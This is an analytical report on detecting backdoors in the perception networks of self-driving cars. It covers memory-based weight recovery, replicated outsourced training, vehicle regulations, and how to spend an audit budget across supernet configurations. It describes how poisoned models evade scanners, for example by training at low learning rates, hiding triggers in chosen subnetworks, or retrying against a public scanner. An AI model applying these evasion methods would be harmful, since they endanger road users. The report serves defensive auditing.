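AiP recovered all 30 test models, the largest of which had 94.6 million weights, and each recovered model had the same accuracy as the original. Recovery took between one and 11 minutes for models running in PyTorch and between 17 minutes and six hours for those in TensorFlow, another common framework.

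To show why recovery matters, the researchers simulated a car that keeps learning from new images of traffic signs, some of them poisoned. Neural Cleanse, run on the recovered weights, identified the correct target label in all 24 of the resulting backdoored networks and took about an hour and a half for each. AEVA, a scanner that only queries the model, found none of the backdoors and took 41 to 58 hours per network. Recovering the weights would therefore be worthwhile here even if it took six hours.

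Neural Cleanse flagged the right label even in networks where the trigger hardly worked, including one with an attack success rate of 1.3%. If that holds up, scanners may detect weakly infected configurations of a supernet more often than we would expect from the low success rates in the VillainNet experiments. I would not rely on this result, though, because the comparison's eight clean entries have almost identical accuracies and may represent only two networks, which is too few to estimate how often the scanner raises false alarms.

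AiP needs a complete copy of the memory, but some processors have protected regions that can't be copied. It also assumes a standard, undisguised framework. The tests used a desktop computer, so a car that runs its networks in custom software would need extra work. Ordinary memory also loses its contents when the power fails, as can easily happen in a serious crash.

### Repeating parts of the training

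Many companies rent computers from cloud providers to train their models. A dishonest provider could add a backdoor during training, and scanning the finished model may not reveal it. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, found that half of their backdoored models escaped the scanning method Neural Cleanse when the attacker trained on the poisoned images at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. They propose having several providers repeat parts of the training to check it.

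The customer divides the training into short stretches and sends them to one main provider, which returns the weights after each stretch. For some stretches, chosen at random, the customer also sends the same starting weights, data and settings to the other providers. Honest providers should return models that behave almost identically, with small differences due to chance, so if a provider also taught its model a backdoor, that model should stand out.

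The customer compares two models by hiding parts of some reference images and recording how each model's answers change. The customer then summarises each model's changes as a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how differently the models behave. Sixteen providers give 120 pairs of models. If at least eight providers are honest, at least 28 pairs contain only honest models, and the distances within those pairs should form a tight cluster. The customer finds the tightest cluster of 28 distances, takes the main provider's seven distances that best fit it, and uses a statistical test to decide whether those seven belong to the cluster.

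In 15 such trials, each with eight honest and eight malicious providers, the method identified all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones.

The cost follows from simple counting. Let *T* be the number of steps in the whole training, *k* the number in each stretch, *m* the number of stretches the customer repeats and *n* the number of providers. Repeating them adds *mk*(*n* − 1) steps. If the attacker needs only one step to plant the backdoor, the chance that the customer checks that step is *p* = *mk*/*T*. The added cost, as a share of the original training, is therefore

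*mk*(*n* − 1) / *T* = *p*(*n* − 1).

With eight providers, each percentage point of detection probability adds 7% to the cost of training. Jia and colleagues found that their statistical test needs about six honest providers to work well, so eight is close to the minimum.

Most backdoors probably take more than one step, because networks tend to forget a backdoor that the attacker doesn't reinforce. An attacker who tampers more often is also more likely to be checked. The table applies the counting to a training run of 45 stretches, the number in the study's CIFAR-10 example. It assumes eight providers and a comparison that never misses a tampered stretch.

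| Stretches repeated | Added training cost | Caught if one stretch is tampered with | Caught if five are | Caught if ten are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 140% | 20% | 69% | 92% |
| 23 | 358% | 51% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 43 | 669% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

This takes a lot of compute compared with scanning. The smaller supernet that Sahni and colleagues trained took 493 GPU-hours, so repeating nine of 45 stretches would add about 690 GPU-hours. That is nearly as much as the largest search in the VillainNet table, which is 748 scans of one GPU-hour each. Repeating 43 stretches would add about 3,300 GPU-hours.

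A supernet would also complicate the comparison. The method compares how models behave, so a backdoor confined to one configuration might not show unless the customer compared that configuration. Comparing the weights directly would cover every configuration, but the researchers found that an attacker can defeat this by lowering the learning rate. Using very short stretches of training with identical random numbers might help, since honest providers would then return nearly the same weights. Nobody appears to have tried this on a supernet.

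The method also assumes that malicious providers don't work together, and it requires the carmaker to send its driving data to every provider. The recommended comparison works only for classifiers, so lane detectors and trajectory predictors would need a different one.

### What these controls miss

Replicated training catches someone who departs from the instructions, but if the instructions contain the poison, every honest provider will reproduce the backdoor. Jia and colleagues also ran the method on models that already had a backdoor, and it correctly cleared the honest providers that continued the training. A carmaker that starts from a compromised public model would get the same clean result.

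| Control | Malicious insider | Poisoned public data | Compromised base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and hashes | Can write false entries, or add the poison before anyone hashes the files | The record describes the poisoned data accurately | The record names the model but can't show that it is unsafe |
| Signed weights and secure boot | Can change the model before someone signs it | No protection | No protection |
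| Replicated training | Can alter the data or code that every provider receives | Every provider trains on the same poison | Every provider starts from the same backdoor |
| Memory recovery | Gives an auditor the weights, but someone still has to scan them | Same | Same |

Insiders are easier to stop than the table suggests if no one person can change the data, approve the training run and sign the result. Separating those jobs forces the attacker to recruit a colleague or steal a second set of credentials. It doesn't help with public data or base models, which an attacker may have tampered with years before the manufacturer downloaded them.

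### The UN rules on security and updates

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The authorities rely largely on shared UN regulations, two of which cover the controls described above.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), on cyber security, requires the manufacturer to run a management system that identifies threats, tests its protections, manages risks from suppliers and monitors vehicles after sale. The manufacturer must also be able to analyse attempted and successful attacks forensically, and a tool like AiP could help with that. The regulation's list of threats includes software manipulated before an otherwise sound update process began, which describes a backdoored model quite well. However, the remedy listed for this threat is a secure update procedure, which would deliver the manipulated file intact.

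UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to protect updates against tampering, keep track of which version each vehicle runs and record data for checking that the software is intact. According to a copy of the text hosted by Glama, this data can be checksums or hashes, and a change to configuration parameters counts as an update. New model weights should therefore count too, even if the surrounding program stays the same.

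### The new regulation on automated driving

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules were not yet binding at the start of December. The Secretary-General received the draft, numbered Regulation 185, on 28 July, and the official notice from the United Nations (2026) allows six months for objections. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

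The regulation contains fewer fixed tests than older vehicle rules. According to the UN session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management system, monitoring of vehicles in service and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough). A manufacturer could include backdoor scans in that evidence, and if they were missing, an assessor could ask why.

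A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, serves countries that belong to a different UN agreement, including the US. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each of these countries decides through its own process whether to adopt such a regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China has written its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new types of automated vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

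### Industry standards and the EU AI Act

Two industry standards provide some of the detail. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to manage cyber security throughout a vehicle's development, including how a manufacturer and its suppliers divide the work. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the data and the evidence behind a learned model. Neither is law, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that authorities use such standards as a reference for the state of the art, so the standards influence approval indirectly.

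A backdoor does not fit neatly under either ISO/PAS 8800 or ISO/SAE 21434. ISO/PAS 8800 mainly concerns inadequate outputs, systematic errors and hardware faults, while ISO/SAE 21434 concerns deliberate attacks but predates most work on securing learned models. If a manufacturer assigns the two standards to separate teams, each team could assume the other is checking for backdoors.

The EU AI Act comes closest to mentioning backdoors explicitly. For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and otherwise address attacks that poison training data or pretrained components. These could reasonably include scanning a model for backdoors. But the Act, as passed in 2024, doesn't apply this article directly to vehicles covered by EU type-approval law. Instead, it requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes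 future vehicle rules under laws such as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which covers general vehicle safety.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles and requires a safety management system and detailed documentation. The Commission amended the rules in March 2026. The AI Act's provisions on poisoning can therefore apply to a car's perception network only through such rules.

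### Does any rule require a backdoor scan?

The vehicle rules don't specifically require manufacturers to scan a model for backdoors. Under Regulations 155 and 156, manufacturers must have processes for managing risk, but they decide which tests each risk calls for. NHTSA's outline of the draft global rules on automated driving lists driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring, but not inspection of a model's weights. The two ISO standards don't prescribe a scan either.

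There are defensible reasons not to require manufacturers by law to scan for backdoors. No scanner works on every kind of driving model, and a scanning requirement could reward manufacturers for choosing a scanner that rarely finds anything. A rule requiring them to explain how they had dealt with backdoors would be harder to satisfy with a token test.

Regulators have started to discuss the gap. The UN forum set up a working group on AI in vehicles in June 2025, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025) lists a proposal for guidance on assessing the datasets behind automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a more recent presentation that proposes an "AI Management System" alongside the existing systems for safety, cyber security and updates. It would cover data handling and model development through company processes rather than technical requirements, so it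 probably wouldn't mandate a scan either. Changes to Regulation 185 itself will take longer, since GlobalAutoRegs reports that the final drafts of the next phase are due by January 2029.

### Do new weights require a new assessment?

Where Regulation 156 applies, the manufacturer has to assess every update and record whether it affects a system that the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval or a new one. A retrained pedestrian detector would normally affect an approved system, while a retrained voice assistant probably wouldn't.

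UN documents are stricter about AI in particular. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises the forum's recommendation that updates should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. A later UN document, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes a retrained system as a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate, verify and assess again before releasing it under Regulation 156. It also states that regulated safety systems do not learn incrementally on the road. That would exclude the scenario in *AI Psychiatry*, where each car gradually develops its own weights. It also makes signatures more useful, because every car of a type can run the same approved file.

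The same principle applies to driver assistance systems, where a human remains responsible for the car. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers these systems, has sections on identifying software and on modifying an approved vehicle type.

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves an update before release. NHTSA can investigate and require a recall afterwards, but a fleet may have been running the new weights for months by then.

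A new assessment also doesn't replace a new search for backdoors, because ordinary validation scenes don't contain the trigger. But the rules require someone to examine the changed model and sign a document about it at a fixed point in each release. Adding a backdoor scan at that point would be simpler than creating a separate procedure.

### Rules about a supplier's country

The US Commerce Department takes a different approach in the connected-vehicle rule it issued in January 2025. From model year 2027, the rule bars manufacturers from knowingly selling passenger vehicles in the US with certain software from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The ban covers software for automated driving and for the vehicle's external communications. A similar ban on communications hardware begins with model year 2030. Companies must declare their compliance and keep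 records to support the declaration.

One argument for such a rule is that auditing has limits. If cryptographers can prove that some backdoors will escape every efficient scan, a regulator can't rely on inspecting the finished model and has to consider who could have tampered with it. A government may be able to force a company under its jurisdiction to cooperate, and the company's engineers may be unable to refuse or to warn customers. Checking a supplier's ownership takes the same effort whether its model has one configuration or 10¹⁹. The rule also addresses dangers that a model scan would never find, such as a remote connection that lets someone send commands to the car.

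The main objection is that a company's ownership doesn't show whether its network has a backdoor, so the rule can exclude a clean network and admit a backdoored one. An employee in Michigan can poison a dataset, as can a stranger who uploads altered photographs to a public collection. The rule's definition covers software that the vehicle runs, but not the images used to train it. The rule also exempts most open-source software, unless someone has modified it for proprietary purposes without sharing the result. It is less clear how this exemption applies to a public pretrained network that a carmaker has fine-tuned in private.

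How much protection the rule gives depends on how much riskier the barred suppliers are, and there is no data on this. Suppose they would otherwise have provided 5% of the models in US cars. The ban would remove about a third of all backdoored models if those suppliers' models were ten times as likely as others to contain a backdoor, but only 5% if they were equally likely. In both cases, most of the backdoored models would come from permitted suppliers.

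## How should a limited audit budget be spent on a vehicle release?

A manufacturer with a limited budget should first cut the number of configurations the car can run, then scan every one that remains. Scanning five configurations costs a few dollars in computing. Sampling at random from a huge supernet costs more and protects less, because the sample will almost certainly miss the few networks the car uses. Engineers' time is usually the larger expense, especially when a scanner raises false alarms.

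### A worked audit plan

The plan below is an illustration with assumed numbers. A manufacturer is about to release a road-sign classifier, built as a supernet, to 100,000 cars. One scan of one configuration takes 15 minutes, between the times measured for K-Arm and DeBackdoor. A GPU-hour costs $2.50, close to the cloud price Sahni and colleagues used when they estimated that training the original Once-for-All supernet cost $2,400.

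| Configurations scanned | Time on one GPU | Time on eight GPUs | Computing cost | Cost per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five approved ones | 75 minutes | 15 minutes | $3 | 0.003 cents |
| 66 at random | 17 hours | 2.3 hours | $41 | 0.04 cents |
| 750 at random | 8 days | 24 hours | $469 | 0.5 cents |
| All 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 620 trillion years | 78 trillion years | $1.4 × 10¹⁹ | $140 trillion |

Using more GPUs finishes the audit sooner but doesn't change the computing cost, because the total number of GPU-hours stays the same. A larger fleet lowers the cost per car. In the first three rows, computing is so cheap that other costs matter more. If engineers' time costs $20,000 per audit, it adds 20 cents per car for 100,000 cars, but $40 per car for 500 robotaxis. Carmakers that buy the same network could share one audit if they all install the same file.

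Unlike the scans of approved configurations, the random scans estimate how common detectable backdoors are across all configurations. If 66 random scans find nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that a scan would reveal a backdoor in fewer than 4.4% of all configurations. If 750 find nothing, the limit falls to 0.4%. Neither result gives the auditor much information about five particular networks, because the chance that 750 random picks from 2.2 × 10¹⁹ configurations include even one of the five is less than one in a thousand trillion.

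With only five networks to check, the manufacturer can examine each one much more thoroughly. The eight days of GPU time needed for 750 short scans would give each approved configuration 37 hours. That is enough to run several scanners, search pairs of source and target classes, and look for more than one kind of trigger.

### Approving a short list

The car's software has to enforce the short list by rejecting every other configuration. The manufacturer can also delete any weights that none of the approved networks uses, so that someone who later tampered with the list could reactivate fewer of the unapproved networks.

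The car loses some ability to match its network to the computing power available. In the mobile supernet that Oygenblik and colleagues attacked, the smallest subnetwork needs 123 million operations per image and the largest needs 445 million. Five evenly spaced subnetworks would be about 80 million operations apart. If the car had capacity for 280 million, it would have to use the one that needs 204 million and leave the remaining capacity idle.

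This would hardly matter for traffic signs. Across the six attacks that Oygenblik and colleagues report on that supernet, the smallest and largest subnetworks differed in accuracy on clean signs by at most 0.7 percentage points, although the largest needs 3.6 times as much computation. The car might therefore not need to switch networks at all for such a task. Larger networks may help more with finding distant pedestrians in a full camera image, which is harder.

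A short list also makes the system slower to adapt to conditions nobody planned for. If the car's computer overheats and has to slow down, the list may not include a network that fits the reduced capacity. The manufacturer should therefore approve at least one very small network as a fallback, and test it as carefully as the others even if it rarely runs.

### Designs with coupled choices

The standard version of CompOFA, the design that ties width to depth, has 243 configurations. This offers more flexibility than five networks and is still few enough to scan completely. At 15 minutes each, scanning them all would take two and a half days on one GPU or just under eight hours on eight, and cost about $150.

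The count leaves out image size, which Sahni and colleagues allow to vary because it doesn't change the network's weights. If the car also switched among the 25 image sizes in the original design, there would be 6,075 combinations. A trigger that works at one size might fail at another, so the auditor would have to either fix the size in advance or scan at every size, which would take 63 days on one GPU.

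Coupling the choices appears to sacrifice very little accuracy. Sahni and colleagues compared the best networks from both designs on a phone, a desktop graphics card and a server processor. For latency targets 1 to 5 milliseconds apart, CompOFA's networks were at least as accurate. The original design's finer steps are too small to matter, because if its networks were spread evenly over their range of operation counts, tens of billions would share each count.

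The networks that CompOFA leaves out don't seem to help the others either. When Sahni and colleagues compared the same configurations in both supernets, those trained in the smaller family were slightly more accurate. Finding a network for a given latency target also took 75 seconds instead of four and a half hours, partly because a search among so few networks can store and reuse each measured latency. These tests used everyday photographs, so a manufacturer would have to repeat them on its own driving data.

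Coupling leaves few enough configurations for the auditor to scan them all. It doesn't prevent the attack, since Oygenblik and colleagues built on CompOFA's software and still confined backdoors to chosen subnetworks.

### Choosing scans by how often a configuration runs

Some manufacturers may want to keep more configurations than they can scan. They can then choose scans according to driving time. Suppose the auditor picks each configuration with a probability equal to the share of driving time in which it runs. The chance that one pick lands on a backdoored configuration is then

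the sum of the shares of driving time for all backdoored configurations,

which is the fraction of driving time in which the fleet is exposed. The same sampling formula as before now limits this exposure. If 300 picks find nothing and the scanner is reliable, the auditor can be 95% confident that backdoored configurations run less than 1% of the time.

Many of those picks will be repeats, which need no second scan. If 20 configurations account for 99% of driving, about 297 of the 300 picks will land on them. The auditor would run around 23 scans in all, which would take less than six hours.

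This approach is weak if an attacker prefers a rare configuration. A network that runs only in storms might account for 0.5% of driving time, but that is 500 hours a day in a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day. The auditor should therefore also scan any configuration that runs when visibility is poor or braking distances are long, however rarely it runs. A new release has no driving logs yet, so the auditor has to estimate each configuration's share of driving time from the previous version or from simulation.

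### Covering arrays

Engineers who test software with many settings face a similar problem. They often use a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values for any two settings (or three, or more) appears at least once. Four on/off switches have 16 combinations, but five tests cover every pair of positions: 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. An array's strength is the number of settings it covers together, so this one has strength two. NIST explains that nobody has a general formula for the smallest possible array, except in the simplest cases.

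The savings grow quickly with the number of settings. CompOFA has five settings with three values each. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists 11 tests as the minimum for covering every pair of values. Covering every complete combination would take 243. If depth and width vary independently, there are ten settings and 59,049 configurations, and 14 tests are enough to cover every pair. At 15 minutes each, the 14 tests would take three and a half hours.

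This works well only if the backdoor depends on a few settings. Suppose it is active whenever the second unit has four layers and the fifth unit is wide. At least one of the 11 tests is guaranteed to include that pair, whereas random sampling would need 26 scans for a 95% chance of finding it. If the backdoor needs all five settings to match, only one of the 243 configurations contains it, and the chance that the 11 tests include that configuration is less than 5%. The VillainNet attack targets one complete configuration and is designed to suppress the backdoor elsewhere, so covering pairs may not help much against it.

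Covering arrays have a good record on hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip. *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic* (Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos) tested an encryption circuit with a 128-bit key. Each trojan was triggered by a particular pattern in eight of the key's bits. There are about 366 trillion ways to choose eight bits and a pattern for them, but 17,544 tests covered them all and activated every trojan tried, usually dozens or hundreds of times. An earlier method needed 11 million tests for the same coverage, according to *Combinatorial Security Testing* (Simos, 2015).

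Random test sets of the same size activated the eight-bit trojans about as often as covering arrays did. This is expected, because a random key matches a given eight-bit pattern once in 256 attempts on average, or about 69 times in 17,544. The chance of no match is roughly one in 10³⁰. A covering array's guarantee that it includes every pattern of a given size matters more for small sets. Eleven random tests missed 5% of all two-bit patterns, while an 11-test covering array missed none. A supernet audit is closer to the small case, because each test is a 15-minute scan.

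Hardware tests have other advantages that a backdoor scan lacks. Voyiatzis and colleagues compared the chip's output with that of a trusted program, so any difference exposed the trojan, but the buyer of a neural network has no trusted copy. Simos points out that trojans that wait for a counter to run out require different tests, and a driving backdoor triggered by a sequence of events could pose the same difficulty. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) makes the more basic objection that trojans are intentional, so methods designed to find accidental bugs don't directly apply. An attacker who expects a test of every pair of settings can make the backdoor depend on more than two.

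Researchers have used covering arrays to generate inputs that test a neural network's behaviour. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) used them to exercise combinations of neuron outputs. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes later methods that combine objects with known labels into new images, or cover combinations of the features a model has learned. Nobody appears to have used a covering array to choose which subnetworks of a supernet to scan for backdoors.

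Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run on the public VillainNet models and could also show which settings the backdoor depends on. SBA Research's *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (2022) describes a way to locate a trojan from the pattern of passed and failed tests. If every flagged subnetwork had four layers in its second unit, for example, the auditor could examine that setting next.

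### Missed backdoors

The figures in the worked plan assume a perfect scanner. If a scanner recognises a backdoor with probability *q*, the chance that one random scan finds it falls from φ to φ*q*. With φ = 1% and *q* = 80%, that chance falls to 0.8%, and the number of scans needed for 95% confidence rises from 299 to 373.

This correction is still too optimistic if the misses have a common cause. If *q* is 80% because the scanner always finds four out of five types of backdoor and never finds the fifth, repeating the scan cannot raise the chance of detection above 80%. Running one scanner five times on each approved network is therefore usually less useful than running two scanners that look for different signs.

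### False alarms across repeated scans

If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean networks and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* scans is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is about 23% for five scans and 97% for 66, so an audit that runs 66 scans would wrongly flag nearly every clean supernet.

| Scans of a clean supernet | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms |
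|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 66 | 97% | 3.3 |
| 243 | over 99.9% | 12 |
| 750 | over 99.9% | 37.5 |

If an engineer needs a day to investigate each alarm, the alarms from 750 scans would take nearly two months and cost far more than the $469 of computing.

The independence assumption is doubtful because the subnetworks share weights and learned from the same images. They may all have the same natural backdoor, and a scanner may flag every one of them for it. Suppose this happens in 4% of clean supernets, and the scanner flags 1% of configurations at random in the rest. The overall false positive rate is still about 5%, but the chance of at least one false alarm in 66 scans drops to about 51%. In the affected supernets, however, nearly all 66 scans would raise an alarm, and a manufacturer could easily mistake this for strong evidence of sabotage.

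A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more backdoors. Xiang and colleagues designed their detector so that the user can set its threshold to give a chosen false positive rate. For the chance of any false alarm in 66 independent scans to stay at 5%, each scan could wrongly flag only about one in 1,300 clean networks. If that stricter threshold lowered *q* from 80% to 50%, the auditor would need 598 scans instead of 373 when φ is 1%, and the extra scans would produce more false alarms.

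Confirming that a scanner meets such a strict limit would also be very hard, because the manufacturer would need to test it on about 3,900 clean networks without a single false alarm. TrojAI's evaluators trained 19,264 models over the whole programme, roughly half of them with backdoors, but the hidden test sets for image classifiers contained only 100 to 288 models each, according to Reese and colleagues. A manufacturer is unlikely to build a larger test set for one sign classifier.

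Checking each alarm is more practical than trying to prevent them all. The auditor can put the reconstructed trigger on new clean images, measure how often it works, and then try it on the other approved configurations. A second scanner can also help, especially one that doesn't rely on reconstruction. A pattern that reliably makes the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs should block the release, whether or not someone planted it.

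### Staged audits

A staged audit runs cheap checks on every network and saves the expensive scans for those that still look suspicious. The cheap checks can include comparing accuracy on each class with the previous release, trying triggers found in earlier audits, and statistically analysing the weights. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has other models to compare them with. Reese and colleagues found it much less effective on large, complex models.

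Suppose a manufacturer wants to scan all 243 configurations of a coupled design, one of which has a backdoor. A one-minute check flags 90% of backdoored networks and 10% of clean ones. A 15-minute scan of the flagged networks then catches 80% of the backdoored ones and flags 5% of the clean ones. The check takes four hours and passes about 25 networks to the scan, which takes another six. Compared with running the 15-minute scan on every network, this cuts the audit from 61 hours to about ten on one GPU and the average number of false alarms from 12 to about one.

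If the two stages make independent errors, using both lowers the probability of catching the backdoor from 80% for the full scan alone to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The drop could be much larger if the attacker knows the first-stage check and designs the backdoor to pass it. The auditor should therefore also fully scan a random sample of the networks that pass the first stage.

Staging isn't worthwhile for a list of five, because full scans take only 75 minutes. It makes more sense across a whole vehicle. If a car had 40 learned models with five configurations each, full scans at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, and longer in practice because many of the models would be larger and slower to scan than a sign classifier. Some would have no suitable scanner, so the first stage might be the only one possible.

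Before relying on a two-stage audit, the manufacturer should measure the audit's errors on models that the people tuning it haven't seen. In TrojAI, teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and the evaluators ran them offline on hidden models. This stopped teams from inspecting a test model by hand and adjusting the detector to suit it. The manufacturer could have one group train the test models and another set up the scanner.

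### What to repeat after each update

An update that doesn't change the model files doesn't require another scan. If an update changes the weights of even one approved configuration, the auditor should normally rescan all five, because retraining one subnetwork also changes weights that others use. The times below are for the same illustrative example.

| What changed | What to repeat | Scanning time on one GPU |
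|---|---|---|
| Other software, with the same model files | Compare the hashes of the weights and the approved list | None |
| The rule for switching among approved configurations | Check that the rule can't select anything else | None |
| One configuration added to the list | Scan the new one fully | 15 minutes |
| Any shared weights | Scan all approved configurations | 75 minutes |
| The software that converts the network for the car's chip | Scan all the converted networks | 75 minutes |
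| The supplier or the pretrained base model | Retest the scanner, scan all approved configurations and sample the rest of the supernet | About 8 days |

The last row includes 750 random scans even though the car can run only five configurations. A backdoor elsewhere in the supernet couldn't activate in the car, but it would be a strong reason to distrust the supplier's other models.

If a manufacturer releases an update every two weeks and each one changes the weights, scanning five configurations per release takes about 33 GPU-hours and costs roughly $80 a year. Even 750 scans would fit between two releases on a single GPU, though they would occupy it for more than half the time. Investigating alarms is more likely to delay a release than scanning is. The manufacturer should decide beforehand who can hold a release and how long an investigation may take, so that the decision isn't made simply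 to meet a deadline.

Triggers found in earlier audits are worth keeping. Trying a few hundred on each new version takes little computing and would show if an old backdoor had returned, perhaps because an engineer restarted training from an old file. This check can't replace a new search, since an attacker who alters the latest version will probably use a new trigger.

### Scans, repairs and redundancy

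To decide whether an audit is worth its cost, a manufacturer can compare that cost with the loss it is likely to prevent. If a release has a backdoor with probability *p*, the audit finds it with probability *q*, and an undetected backdoor would cost *L* on average, the audit pays for itself when

*p* × *q* × *L* > the cost of the audit.

If an audit costs $20,000, almost all of it for engineers, *q* = 80%, and one release in 1,000 has a backdoor, the audit is worthwhile when the expected loss exceeds $25 million. A recall and lawsuits after a fatal crash could plausibly cost that much. If only one release in a million has a backdoor, the loss would have to exceed $25 billion. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and the result depends on *p* far more than on the price of a GPU-hour. Once the scanner works and runs automatically, five more scans cost about $3, so the break-even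 loss at one in a million falls to about $4 million, excluding the cost of investigating any alarms.

A repair can work on backdoors that the scanner doesn't recognise, so it adds protection that further scans may not. However, the manufacturer also has to pay for retesting the model. Engineers who plan to do both should scan the model before repairing it, because the repair may weaken a trigger enough to hide it from the scanner while leaving it effective on some frames. They should also scan the repaired version, because that is what goes into the cars.

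A redundant sensor at $50 per car would cost $5 million for the fleet, more than 10,000 times as much as the computing for 750 scans. That would be hard to justify as a defence against backdoors alone, but a second sensor or a safety monitor also protects against glare, dirt and ordinary errors, which every fleet encounters. A manufacturer that already needs one for those reasons gets protection against backdoors at little extra cost.

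Limiting who can change the model draws on the same budget. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the company's model training by altering code. They also describe how Apple runs AI on short-lived systems that it regularly rebuilds, which makes it harder for an insider's changes to persist. For a manufacturer that trains its own networks, such controls may prevent more attacks than a second week of scanning would find.

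In the illustration, it makes sense to first lock the car to five configurations, then scan them all with two different scanners, and then make sure a safety monitor works independently of the classifier. Any remaining money should go to models that have no tested scanner, either to repair them or to build the test collections a new scanner would need. Running 750 random scans of the sign classifier is the lowest priority.

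### The case against relying on audits

If the manufacturer uses a public scanner that takes 15 minutes, a dishonest supplier can run the same scanner on its own model, adjust the backdoor and try again until the model passes. A short list of configurations stops the supplier from hiding the backdoor in a network that nobody scans, but the supplier can still try to defeat the scanner. The manufacturer can make this harder by keeping its choice of scanners, test images and thresholds secret, and by changing them between releases. Even so, cryptographers have shown that certain kinds of backdoor can evade every efficient audit.

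A passed audit can also do harm if people trust it too much. In the procedure that Xiang and colleagues describe, the user discards a model if the detector finds a backdoor and otherwise certifies it for use. "Certified" is a strong word for a model that has passed one search for faint patterns. A manager who sees that word in a report might cancel the second sensor or accept a supplier with poor records, which could leave the car less safe than if the model had not been audited.

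It is also unclear whether backdoors deserve the attention, since no one has publicly documented one in a production car, while ordinary perception errors happen regularly. Engineers who are investigating false alarms from a backdoor scanner can't work on those errors. This is a good argument against 750 scans with 37 false alarms, but a much weaker one against five scans, which on average produce one false alarm in every four releases and may reveal natural backdoors that the engineers would want to correct anyway.

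Despite these objections, the small audit still seems worthwhile, but only as an addition to other protections. A manufacturer can test whether it relies too heavily on audits by assuming that the next one misses a backdoor. Engineers can deliberately make the sign classifier return the wrong label, in a simulator or on a closed track, and see whether the rest of the car prevents a crash. If it doesn't, the manufacturer should improve those other protections before buying a better scanner.
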